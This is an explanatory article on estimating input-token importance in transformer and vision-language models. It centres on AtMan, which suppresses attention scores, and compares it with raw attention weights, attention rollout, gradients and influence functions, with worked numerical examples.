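# Estimating Token Importance in Transformers by Perturbing Attention

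## What does it mean for an input token to matter to a model's output?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are small units such as pieces of words or patches of an image. Most current language models are transformers, as are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and generate text. Token attribution scores each input token by its influence on a particular output. For example, someone who asks a model for the hourly wage in an employment contract may want to know whether the answer came from the pay clause or from elsewhere in the document.

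We must define a token's influence precisely before we can measure it, and the definition depends on how the model computes its output from its input.

### From text and images to probabilities

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The Gemma 4 family of open models has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each entry, and text enters the network as a sequence of these vectors, which are called embeddings.

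Images have no vocabulary, so a vision-language model has to turn pixels into vectors of the same size as its text embeddings. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to do this. Software cuts the image into squares of 14×14 pixels, and a separate transformer, the vision encoder, computes a vector for each square. A small network then merges each 2×2 block of vectors into one and projects it into the space of the text embeddings. The resulting image tokens go into the same sequence as the text tokens.

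The number of image tokens limits how finely any token-based method can locate evidence. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 divides an 896×896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 tokens. Each token therefore represents a 56×56-pixel square. That location is approximate because the vision encoder mixes information between patches, so a token from the edge of the image can carry information about an object in the middle. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder and projects raw 48×48-pixel patches directly, so each image token starts with information from only its own pixels. By contrast, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that has an encoder and also injects features from several of the encoder's layers into later layers of the language model, so image information enters at more than one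 point.

The model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a number for every vocabulary entry, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the next step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

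P(y₁, y₂, … | image, prompt) = P(y₁ | image, prompt) × P(y₂ | image, prompt, y₁) × …

### How attention moves information between tokens

Attention is the part of the network that carries information from one token to another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer with this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

For every token, the model multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what kind of information the token can provide, and the value is the information passed on. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into matrices. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps the results from growing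 with d.

The attention scores, QKᵀ/√d, can be any real number. The softmax turns the scores for one query into attention weights, which sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token with a score of 0 still gets 9% of the attention. Removing it altogether requires setting its score to minus infinity, which raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

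Text generators use the same method in their causal mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity so that each prediction depends only on what came before. Some vision-language models relax this rule for images, whose parts have little natural order. In ZAYA1-VL-8B, all image tokens can attend to one another.

A model runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight. A feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network together form a layer, and a model stacks dozens of layers. A skip connection around each of these two parts adds the part's input to its output, so a token's own vector passes up through the layers and each layer only adds to it.

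Information can therefore take many routes. A token may affect the answer directly, through a head at the final position, or indirectly, by changing the vectors of other tokens that the final position attends to in later layers. Indirect routes matter a good deal in current models. In most sizes of Gemma 4, for example, five of every six attention layers cover only a window of nearby tokens, according to Google DeepMind.

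### The loss of the target tokens

An attribution has to refer to some output. The target tokens are the output tokens whose probability one wants to explain. They can be the answer that the model gave or any other text. The usual measure is their cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of their probability:

L = −[log P(y₁ | input) + log P(y₂ | input, y₁) + …]

The loss is near 0 for a likely answer and rises as the answer becomes less likely. *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with the target "fries". The loss was 1.72, a probability of about 18%. Weakening the model's attention to "burgers" raised the loss to 14.2, a probability below one in a million. By this measure, "burgers" mattered more to "fries" than any other word in the prompt.

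Because the loss is logarithmic, it measures relative changes in the answer's probability. Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Their losses are 0.69 and 1.61, or 2.30 together. If weakening some input token cuts the second probability to 0.05, the total rises to 3.69. The increase of 1.39 is the logarithm of 4, because the answer has become four times less likely. A fall from 2% to 0.5% would raise the loss by the same amount, so an input token can get a large attribution for an answer that the model would hardly ever have given. If weakening an input token lowers the loss, that token was making the answer less likely.

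Summing the loss over a long answer also combines tokens that depend on different things. In the sentence "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", an example from *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026), "floral" depends on the picture, while "is" follows mostly from grammar. Someone interested in the picture may learn more from the attribution for "floral" alone than from the attribution for the whole sentence.

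### Two ways to measure influence

Perturbation methods test whether a token matters by changing something about it, running the model again and comparing the losses. They need only forward passes, meaning ordinary runs from input to output, but they need many of them, one for the unchanged input and one more for each token or group of tokens tested. What counts as mattering depends partly on the change, because deleting a token, replacing it with a blank and weakening the attention to it may rank tokens in different orders.

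The other way is to use gradients. A gradient contains a slope for each number in the input, which is how fast the loss would change if that number changed slightly. A single backward pass computes the slopes for every token by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input, but it requires keeping intermediate results of the forward pass in memory. Gradient-based methods then turn the slopes into attributions.

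Even a perfectly accurate gradient can disagree with a perturbation, because a slope describes only very small changes. Suppose the loss is L = log(1 + e^(−10s)), where *s* is the strength of the evidence in one token and is currently 1. The slope is only −0.00045, because there is so much evidence that losing a little of it barely changes the loss. Extrapolating from that slope gives an increase of 0.00045 if the evidence is removed entirely. In fact, setting *s* to 0 raises the loss by 0.69, about 1,500 times as much, and the probability of the answer drops from nearly 1 to one half.

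Perturbation has a different weakness. A large change can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and part of the measured effect then comes from the input being unusual rather than from the token's removal.

### Why attention weights are a poor substitute

Attention weights don't necessarily measure how much each input token influences the output, though they look like an attribution because they are positive and sum to 1. The model computes them anyway, so they could be read without a separate analysis.

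But a token's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. Attention multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results, so a token with a large weight and a very short vector contributes almost nothing. If two tokens have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and vectors of length 0.1 and 3, their contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.6. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found that in BERT, an early text encoder, punctuation and the markers that separate passages had very large weights but short transformed value vectors, so the two largely cancelled out. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separators but −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so the cancellation mainly affects special tokens and punctuation.

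Vision-language models have image tokens of this kind too. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that certain image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 had high attention weights in the same places whether the text token was "knife" or "cup". Removing these tokens did not significantly affect the model's responses. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that such tokens have much smaller value vectors than their weights would suggest. In one example, removing them moved nearly all their weight (0.051 out of 0.053) to similar tokens in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text. A heat map of raw attention would show these image tokens as some of the most important in the image.

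Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the token with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer fell. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images, confidence rose instead in 40% of cases. Multiplying the weights by their gradients, which can be negative, reduced this to 6%. The models in that test picked from a fixed list of answers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to text generators, but attention weights are never negative in those models either.

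Perhaps the most basic problem is that the weights are not specific to any particular output. At the end of the burger prompt, the model computes one set of weights and uses it to compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so the weights are the same whether one asks about "fries" or "salad". Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *AttnLRP*. They add that attention leaves out the rest of the model, including the feed-forward networks, where other researchers have located much of a language model's factual knowledge.

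### Attention rollout

There is one problem that attention weights can partly solve by themselves. The weights in a late layer refer to vectors in that layer, and by then each vector is a mixture of many input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. Rollout averages the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix W. It then accounts for the skip connection by assuming that half of each vector comes from attention and half carries over unchanged:

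A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Here I is the identity matrix, which maps each position to itself. Multiplying the matrices A from all layers gives an estimate of each input token's share in each final position.

Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. As a reference, they blanked out each word in turn and measured the change in the probability of the correct class. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. This is a big improvement, but the model was very small and had no causal mask. On a pretrained sentiment classifier, with input gradients as the reference, both methods correlated poorly (0.09 and 0.13, respectively).

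Rollout still ignores the values, the feed-forward networks and the output, so Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, treat it as a description of how attention spreads and explicitly not as a faithful attribution. They also analyse how multiplying so many matrices can make the rows of the product nearly identical, which gives every position almost the same profile of input tokens. This tendency grew stronger with depth in their models, which predicted age from metabolic measurements. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout for vision transformers as a close readout of how information moves through the network, but grants that it does not distinguish between classes.

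The causal mask makes this problem worse in text generators by biasing rollout towards early tokens. If the second of two tokens gives a weight of 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to itself in every layer, the first token's share in the second position under rollout is 0.3 after one layer and 0.51 after two. After 34 layers, the depth of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it is above 0.99999. Nothing can flow the other way, because the mask stops the first token from attending to the second. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and advised users to correct for the number of tokens that each position can attend to.

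Deiseroth and colleagues tried rollout on generative models in 2023. They appended the target to the prompt and collected attention from the target positions only, so the result depends somewhat on the target, though still not on its probability. They compared the attributions with regions that people had marked as relevant. They define precision as the percentage of the total attribution that falls inside the marked region, and recall as the average score of the marked tokens, as a percentage of the highest score in the input.

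| Test (2023 results) | Rollout precision | Rollout recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImages (objects in photographs) | 43.6 | 1.3 |
| SQuAD (answers in a paragraph of text) | 23.1 | 53.4 |

The image result is even weaker than it looks. The marked objects covered 56% of the image on average, so a map with the same score everywhere would have a precision of about 56. The tiny recall is consistent with Deiseroth and colleagues' observation that the last two image patches received nearly all the attribution. They suggest that the causal mask may be responsible, but this is only a guess, and it doesn't fit well with the earlier warning, which was about the first tokens in the sequence rather than the last image patches. Dropping the final patch improved the scores but left that patch with no attribution.

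On SQuAD, the marked answers made up only about 2% of the text, so rollout's precision of 23.1 is roughly ten times what uniform scores would get. It is still far below the 73.7 that the same team reported for AtMan. However, the team was comparing its own method with its own adaptation of rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema had tested only on encoders.

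## How does weakening attention to a token reveal its importance?

AtMan, short for "attention manipulation", estimates the importance of an input token by weakening the model's attention to it and measuring how much less likely the target tokens become. Deiseroth and colleagues designed it for models that generate text, including vision-language models. It modifies only the attention scores, leaving the prompt and the model's parameters unchanged.

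### The algorithm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and the target tokens, and record the loss of the target tokens.
2. Pick an input token *i*. In every head of every layer, multiply column *i* of the attention scores by 1 − f and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model again with this change and record the new loss.
4. Subtract the original loss from the new one. The difference is the attribution of token *i*.
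5. Undo the change and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next input token.

The suppression factor f sets the strength of the perturbation. Deiseroth and colleagues use 0.9, which shrinks the scores in the chosen column to a tenth of their size. In their burger example, "burgers" gets an attribution of about 12.5, which means suppressing it makes "fries" roughly 260,000 times less likely. If the target has several tokens, the method averages their losses instead of adding them, which changes the size of the attributions but not their order.

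Each row of the score matrix belongs to a query and each column to a key, so column *i* contains every query's score for token *i*. *AtPatch* (2026), which presents a method for debugging transformers, interprets the columns of the attention map in the same way. The formula in the AtMan paper attaches f to the row index, but the text specifies the column. Scaling a row would change what token *i* takes in from the rest of the prompt rather than how strongly the queries attend to token *i*. The software applies the causal mask after the multiplication, so earlier tokens still can't attend to later ones.

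In the earlier softmax example, three tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0 and weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the first score by 0.1 changes the scores to 0.2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.20. The first token loses more than half of its weight but still gets a quarter of the attention, and the weight it loses goes to the other two tokens.

Multiplication doesn't always weaken attention, though. Scores of −1, −2 and −3 produce the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But multiplying −1 by 0.1 gives −0.1, which raises the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.83. So the effect of AtMan's multiplication depends on an offset that otherwise makes no difference to the model, and in some heads it may well increase attention to the token it is meant to suppress.

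Adding a negative number to the score avoids this problem. Adding log(0.1), about −2.3, divides the token's share by ten before the softmax rescales the weights, whatever the sign of the score. In the example, the first token's weight falls to 0.17 with either set of scores. Deiseroth and colleagues tried this variant because a score of 0 still gives a token some attention. They found it slightly better than multiplication for suppressing single tokens and slightly worse for suppressing groups of similar tokens. *Explanation*, the reference page for Aleph Alpha's explanation service, lists addition as the default, with a factor of 0.1 and no suppression of similar tokens, which fits those results. The alternative setting shifts the scores by their minimum before multiplying them, apparently to deal with negative scores, but this is a guess because the published formula contains a doubled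 minus sign.

### Why the change covers every layer

Information can travel from token *i* to the answer in any layer, but only through attention. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of how small disturbances spread through generated text, notes that disturbances cannot spread if each token can attend only to itself. Weakening column *i* in every layer therefore weakens every route out of position *i*, including indirect routes through other tokens.

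When Deiseroth and colleagues changed only one layer, the attributions were clearly worse, although layers in the second half of the network seemed to contribute more than those in the first. They hypothesize that the method needs a "critical mass" of layers because skip connections let information bypass any single one, and initial experiments support this.

But by the upper layers, the vector at a token's position also contains information about other tokens, and weakening attention to that position weakens all of it. The vector at the position of "burgers", for example, also contains information about "Ben likes to eat". Deiseroth and colleagues conjecture that skip connections keep the flow of information through the network fairly consistent, which would limit the problem. Where the conjecture fails, AtMan would credit a token with information from its neighbours, as with a full stop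 that has collected a summary of its sentence.

The last token of the prompt has the opposite problem. The model predicts "fries" from the vector at the position of "and", and the skip connections carry that vector through the layers regardless of attention. Weakening attention to "and" does not block this route, so AtMan probably understates how much the last token matters.

Even with these limits, weakening attention can show whether attending to a token helps the model, which attention weights alone cannot. Corrupted words in a reasoning problem, for example, draw attention. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether this attention is a harmful distraction by suppressing it in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell, so the model was still extracting something useful from the corrupted words.

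### The derivation from influence functions

Deiseroth and colleagues derive their method from influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if an example had been missing from its training data. Retraining the model without the example would measure this directly, but that takes far too much computation for a large model. An influence function instead extrapolates from the slope of the loss with respect to ε, a tiny change in the example's weight in training. Rubinstein and Hopkins, in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, describe this as a first-order Taylor approximation, meaning a straight line.

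In simplified notation, the AtMan paper writes the influence of an input token on the target as

dL(θ_ε)/dε at ε = 0 ≈ L(θ₋ᵢ) − L(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and θ₋ᵢ for the parameters it would have had if it had never seen token *i* in training. Because θ₋ᵢ is unknown, Deiseroth and colleagues replace it with the existing model under weakened attention to token *i*. The right-hand side then equals the difference in loss that the algorithm computes.

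The step marked ≈ replaces a slope with a finite difference. This is harmless, because AtMan never computes the slope. Using weakened attention in place of a retrained model is much harder to justify.

Weakening attention to "burgers" reduces how much the model takes from one position in one prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights, so everything the model learned about burgers remains. Training a model on text without the word "burgers" would have broader effects. The word's vector would stay close to its random starting value, the model would learn less about fast food in general, and "fries" might become less likely even after "milkshakes and".

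Removing a token from the training data and weakening attention to it would also rank tokens differently. If a prompt contains "burgers" twice, retraining without the word can't distinguish the two occurrences, whereas AtMan can give one a high attribution and the other a low one. A model trained without "and" would be bad at English generally, but weakening attention to a single "and" usually has very little effect. The retraining definition doesn't work for images, because a patch from a new photograph almost certainly never occurred in the training data. Leaving it out would change nothing, so its influence under that definition would be zero.

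Deiseroth and colleagues didn't retrain any model to check the replacement. Even a successful check against influence functions would have offered little reassurance, because influence functions are unreliable for large networks. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on What Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa and colleagues (2023) note that existing estimates poorly predict the effect of removing an example and retraining, and they analyse five assumptions behind the estimates that are problematic for modern networks. According to Rubinstein and Hopkins, the estimates tend to be too low, especially when a model has many parameters relative to its training samples. Schioppa and colleagues did use influence functions to correct mistaken predictions, by briefly training models on the examples the functions had picked out, but AtMan isn't meant for debugging a model through its training data.

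So the derivation works better as an analogy than as a proof, but AtMan doesn't depend on it. The increase in loss measures how much less likely the text becomes when the model attends less to this position, and this can be understood without reference to training. Deiseroth and colleagues come close to this view in their final remarks, where they say AtMan shows which input makes the generation diverge, even if the result isn't what a person would have expected.

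The AtMan paper gives another reason for changing attention scores rather than the input. Blanking out a word or an image patch gives the model an input unlike its training data, and the paper argues that AtMan avoids this because it doesn't change the value vectors. This is true of the first layer, where the output of attention is still a weighted average of the usual values. From the second layer on, the model computes its values from vectors that the suppression has already altered. The resulting shift is probably smaller than the one caused by greying out a patch.

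### Steering a model with the same operation

The text a model generates under suppression is some evidence that the model still works sensibly. Deiseroth and colleagues gave a model a prompt whose continuation depends mainly on two words, "soccer" and "math". Suppressing one of these words moved the continuation away from that subject, and amplifying it moved the continuation towards that subject. Amplification uses a negative f, so f = −0.5 multiplies the scores by 1.5.

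Aleph Alpha turned this into a product feature. Its documentation page *Attention manipulation (AtMan)* gives an example in which Lucas likes soccer and basketball. The model normally continues that Lucas will play soccer today, but with "soccer" suppressed, it continues that he will play basketball with friends. In another example, someone has bought a game and a party hat, and the model normally continues that they will wear the hat while playing. With "game" amplified, the continuation no longer includes the hat.

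These continuations are grammatical and change in the intended direction, which wouldn't happen if suppression simply broke the model. However, a vendor or the method's inventors selected these examples, and neither source reports how often steering fails.

Steering and attribution are the same intervention with a different output. To steer, one lets the altered model write. To attribute, one keeps the text fixed and measures how much less likely it has become. An older version of Aleph Alpha's *Explainability* lists the results for the prompt "I am French. My favourite food is" and the completion "cheese":

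| Word | Attribution for "cheese" |
|---|---|
| French | 1.21 |
| I | 0.83 |
| food | 0.79 |
| favourite | 0.77 |
| (full stop) | 0.45 |
| My | 0.19 |
| is | −0.01 |
| am | −0.25 |

Suppressing "French" makes "cheese" about 3.4 times less likely, while suppressing "am" makes it slightly more likely. The top of the ranking is plausible, but "I" scores higher than "food" and the full stop scores higher than "My", which doesn't make much sense given the sentence's meaning. One possible reason is that language models often give the first token a lot of attention whatever it is, so suppressing it disturbs the whole computation.

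Negative scores can show that a word makes the completion less likely, which attention weights cannot. In the current version of the page, Aleph Alpha changes the prompt so that it also mentions a programmer, and the completion becomes "pizza". "French" still has the largest effect of any word, but its score is now negative because it makes "pizza" less likely.

The same page recommends using attributions to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but made-up answers. Aleph Alpha concludes that an answer is a hallucination if the context contributes nothing to it, but a low attribution for the context is only a reason to check the answer and can't show that it is false. In an example from the AtMan paper, a question about the number of wheels on a bike follows an employment contract. The contract rightly gets no credit for the target, "two", which is correct and comes from the model's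 general knowledge.

AtMan can also give high attribution to text that doesn't contain the answer word for word, so it can highlight relevant clauses that a search for matching words would miss. For the same contract, Deiseroth and colleagues asked for the country, with "United States" as the target, and AtMan highlighted the clause about the laws of Michigan. When they asked for the date in a numerical format, it highlighted the clause with the date written out in words.

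### Why suppressing one token at a time can fail

Single-token suppression works badly when the evidence for an answer appears in several places, as is normal in images. Most of the AtMan experiments use MAGMA, a vision-language model that adds an image encoder and adapters (small trainable modules) to an existing language model. MAGMA represents a picture as 144 tokens. A panda that fills half the picture covers about 70 of them, and "panda" will remain likely after suppressing any one of them.

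Perturbing tokens one at a time can give very small attributions when the model can do without any single token, even if the tokens matter together. Consider again the loss L = log(1 + e^(−10s)), where *s* is the strength of the evidence, and suppose that ten tokens each supply a tenth of it. Removing one token lowers *s* from 1 to 0.9 and raises the loss by 0.00008. Removing all ten raises it by 0.69, nearly 900 times the sum of the ten separate attributions, which is only 0.0008. As shown earlier, the gradient of this loss can also miss important evidence.

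In practice, suppressing one token at a time produces incorrect maps. In Deiseroth and colleagues' examples with a frog, a sheep, a fish and a polar bear, this method only occasionally highlighted the animal and often marked a token at an edge instead. They take this as a sign that information accumulates around such edges as it passes through the layers.

Text can be redundant too. If a contract states the wage in two clauses, suppressing either one leaves the other available to the model, so both may receive low attributions. A user of the hallucination check would then wrongly conclude that the answer had no basis in the contract.

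The obvious remedy is to suppress several tokens together, but this requires choosing which ones to group. Aleph Alpha lets users divide an image into 12×12, 6×6 or 3×3 tiles, or treat the whole image as one tile. A large tile may cover a whole object, but it also covers the surrounding background and shows only roughly where the object is. AtMan instead groups tokens by similarity.

### Suppressing similar tokens together

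Before the first layer, each token has an embedding vector **t**. The similarity between tokens *i* and *k* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sᵢₖ = (**t**ᵢ · **t**ₖ) / (|**t**ᵢ| |**t**ₖ|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. To measure the importance of token *i*, the correlated version of AtMan suppresses both token *i* and every token *k* that is similar enough to it.

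The strength of this extra suppression should depend on the similarity. An identical token should get the full factor, 1 − f, and an unrelated token should keep its scores, which means a factor of 1. Interpolating between the two in a straight line gives

factor for token *k* = sᵢₖ(1 − f) + (1 − sᵢₖ) × 1 = 1 − f·sᵢₖ

Deiseroth and colleagues write this factor in the equivalent form (1 − f) + f(1 − sᵢₖ). The formula applies only if sᵢₖ is at least κ, the similarity threshold, which they set to 0.7. Otherwise the factor is 1. The software computes the similarities once, from the first-layer embeddings, and uses the same factors in all layers.

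A small example shows how this works. Suppose that an image has four tokens with two-dimensional embeddings: the panda's face (3, 4), its ear (4, 3), its paw (5, 0) and some bamboo (−3, 4). All four vectors have length 5, so dividing each dot product by 25 gives the similarities:

| | Face | Ear | Paw | Bamboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Ear | 0.96 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
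| Paw | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | −0.60 |
| Bamboo | 0.28 | 0 | −0.60 | 1 |

With f = 0.9 and κ = 0.7, each choice of token leads to a different set of factors:

| Chosen token | Factor for face | Factor for ear | Factor for paw | Factor for bamboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| Ear | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Paw | 1 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Bamboo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Without the threshold, choosing the paw would multiply the bamboo's scores by 1 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 1.54, so the measurement would mix suppression of the paw with amplification of the bamboo. However, the threshold creates an abrupt change in how tokens are treated. A token with a similarity of 0.70 has its scores cut to 37% of their original values, while a token with a similarity of 0.69 keeps its scores unchanged.

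The example also shows that an attribution now belongs to a group of tokens. Choosing the ear suppresses the whole panda, whereas choosing the face does not suppress the paw. The ear will therefore probably get the highest attribution, because its embedding lies in the middle of the group. This hardly matters for finding the panda, but it does mean that a high attribution for the ear is not evidence that the model recognised the panda by its ear. If the picture contains two pandas, suppressing one will also tend to suppress the other, and the map cannot show which of them the model relied on.

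Deiseroth and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a panda, the target "panda" and three perturbations. One suppresses a single token, another suppresses the same token together with its similar neighbours, and the third suppresses an unrelated token and its neighbours. The unrelated group is a useful control because suppressing many tokens at once might raise the loss whatever they depict. Comparing the two groups helps to rule this out, but only if they are of similar size. In the test on OpenImages photographs, the version that suppresses similar tokens together matched the marked objects better than single-token suppression did, and the stray marks at the edges disappeared from the four animal pictures.

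Cosine similarity is useful here only if similar embeddings represent similar content. MAGMA's image encoder comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and Deiseroth and colleagues credit this training as the reason why cosine similarity works. Other models may be less suitable. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 projects raw pixels without an encoder, so its first-layer embeddings can only reflect colour and texture within a patch. A panda's white face might then be more similar to a patch of snow than to the panda's black ear.

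Before the first layer of a text model, the vector for a word piece doesn't depend on its context (if the model adds position information later). Suppressing one "bank" would therefore suppress every other "bank" in the document, whether it refers to a river or to finance, and might not suppress "lender" at all. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that similarities from a separate text encoder such as BERT could help. For images, they also tried alternatives, including similarities between queries and keys in each layer, but none did as well as the first-layer cosine similarity.

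### Attributions across images, text and positions

AtMan works the same way for a piece of a word and a piece of a picture. In MAGMA, both are tokens in one sequence, each with its own column of attention scores. Both kinds of attribution are changes in the same loss, so they are directly comparable. In one example from Deiseroth and colleagues, the model answers "white" when asked the colour of a bathtub. The highest attributions go to the words "tub" and "color" and to an edge of the tub in the picture. In a similar example from Aleph Alpha with a picture of a guitar, the word "instrument" and the tile with the guitar's head contribute most.

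Some vision-language models divide their tokens among several transformers. BLIP (2022) has one for the image, another for the question and a third that writes the answer. Information passes between them through cross-attention, in which the queries come from one transformer and the keys and values from another. Deiseroth and colleagues applied AtMan only inside BLIP's image encoder. Suppressing a patch there reduces its effect on the vectors of other patches, but the patch's own vector still leaves the encoder, and later parts of the model can attend to it at full strength. AtMan nevertheless matched the marked objects somewhat better than the gradient-based method they tested on the same encoder. This suggests that the encoder spreads information about an object widely among its patches, so that weakening the exchange between them noticeably impairs the model.

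Text generators compute a probability distribution at every position in the sequence, so each perturbed run gives the change in loss for every word of the prompt as well as for the answer. After 144 runs, one for each image token, a user with a 20-word question has 20 maps of the picture, one for each word. A gradient-based method would need a separate backward pass for each map. Because each distribution covers the whole vocabulary, the same runs can also provide maps for "panda", "bear" and "bamboo" as alternative answers, at least if each is a single token.

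Maps at earlier positions sometimes highlight things that the map for the answer misses. In a counting example, the model answers "two", but the animals are highlighted in the map at the word "animals" in the prompt, not in the map for the answer. Perhaps the model located the animals while processing that word and then used the result to count them. When Deiseroth and colleagues asked "Does the man ride a horse?" about a picture of a man on a bike, the map at one position in the question highlighted the man, and the map at another highlighted the bike.

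A map at "animals" refers to the prediction at that position and is not an attribution for "two". To connect the map to "two", one would also want to know that "two" depended on the word "animals", which the text part of the attribution for "two" can show. One might also pick a position because its map looks best. Deiseroth and colleagues admit that it's often unclear where the right explanation should appear. In a question about "the man on the left", for example, a model with a causal mask processes "man" before the words that identify which man the question is about.

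### Where the attributions go wrong

Deiseroth and colleagues report that joint attributions for images and text work best when the target is something other than "yes" or "no", but they don't explain why. A likely reason is that these answers are easy to guess. If suppressing attention to the relevant part of the picture leaves the model giving each answer a probability of 50%, the loss rises by at most 0.69, however important that part was. By contrast, if the probability of "white" falls from 90% to 1%, the loss rises by 4.5. In addition, a "no" often depends on an object, such as a horse, being absent from the picture, so there is no patch that contains it.

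AtMan's maps also contain spurious marks at the edges of images. Correlated suppression removed them from the four animal pictures, but Deiseroth and colleagues still found such artifacts elsewhere. The gradient-based method they compared with AtMan produced similar but more severe artifacts, so the model may be the cause. They mention two possible reasons, MAGMA's adapters and its token-by-token generation, but did not investigate either.

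AtMan sometimes highlights different text from what people marked as the answer. In one paragraph with three questions, it recovered the first marked answer completely, the second partly and the third not at all, though the words it highlighted for the third seemed related to the answer. We can't tell from a single case whether the method failed or the model really used different words. Deiseroth and colleagues also found that AtMan works better on models with additional training for chat, probably because that training makes them rely more on the text they are given.

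## How strongly should attention be perturbed?

AtMan's suppression factor f ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, and the value chosen affects what an attribution means. Weakening attention to a token slightly shows how sensitive the answer is to that token while the rest of the computation stays almost the same, whereas removing attention completely shows whether the model can do without it. The two results can differ, so an attribution is hard to interpret without knowing the suppression strength.

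### The sweep behind f = 0.9

Deiseroth and colleagues tried a range of values for f and the similarity threshold κ on a random subset of OpenImages photographs. They chose f = 0.9 and κ = 0.7 based on precision and recall against human-marked objects, and used these values in all later experiments. They report that full masking always did worse.

The sweep is good evidence that these values suit one task, in which a vision-language model names the object in a photograph, but weaker evidence that they suit others. The best κ depends on how similar a model's embeddings are to one another, and the SQuAD test used a different model and text instead of images. The sweep also optimised localization, and the strength that best locates an object may not be the one that best predicts how the model's output changes. Deiseroth and colleagues accept that other values may suit other datasets and uses.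 They ran the competing methods without tuning them, so the sweep may have given AtMan a small advantage on OpenImages, though not on SQuAD.

The sweep is weak evidence against full masking. The masking runs suppressed single tokens, while the runs that beat them suppressed groups of similar tokens, so they differed in grouping as well as in suppression strength. Deiseroth and colleagues take the result as a sign that information is scattered across tokens, which is an argument for grouping. They also describe masking as multiplying a score by 1 − f, but a score of 0 still leaves the token some attention. We therefore can't tell from the sweep whether setting the scores of a whole group to minus infinity would do better or worse than weakening them.

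### Multiplying scores or adding to them

Multiplying a token's score h by 1 − f subtracts f × h from it, so the attention the token loses depends on h as well as f. With f = 0.9, a score of 5 falls by 4.5, which divides the token's weight relative to every other token by about 90, while a score of 1 falls by 0.9, which divides it by only about 2.5. Adding log(1 − f) instead lowers the score by the same amount whatever its value, so f = 0.9 always divides the relative weight by 10.

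The table extends the earlier example with three tokens to other values of f. Both operations apply to the first token.

| f | First token's weight after multiplying (scores 2, 1, 0) | After multiplying (scores −1, −2, −3) | After adding log(1 − f) (either set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0 |

The basic attention formula doesn't fix the offset of the scores, because adding the same vector to every key shifts all the scores for a query equally and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Multiplying scores distorts attention most where a head ignores a token. If a token has a score of −3 and its only competitor has a score of 2, the token gets 0.7% of the attention. Multiplying its score by 0.1 raises this to 9%.

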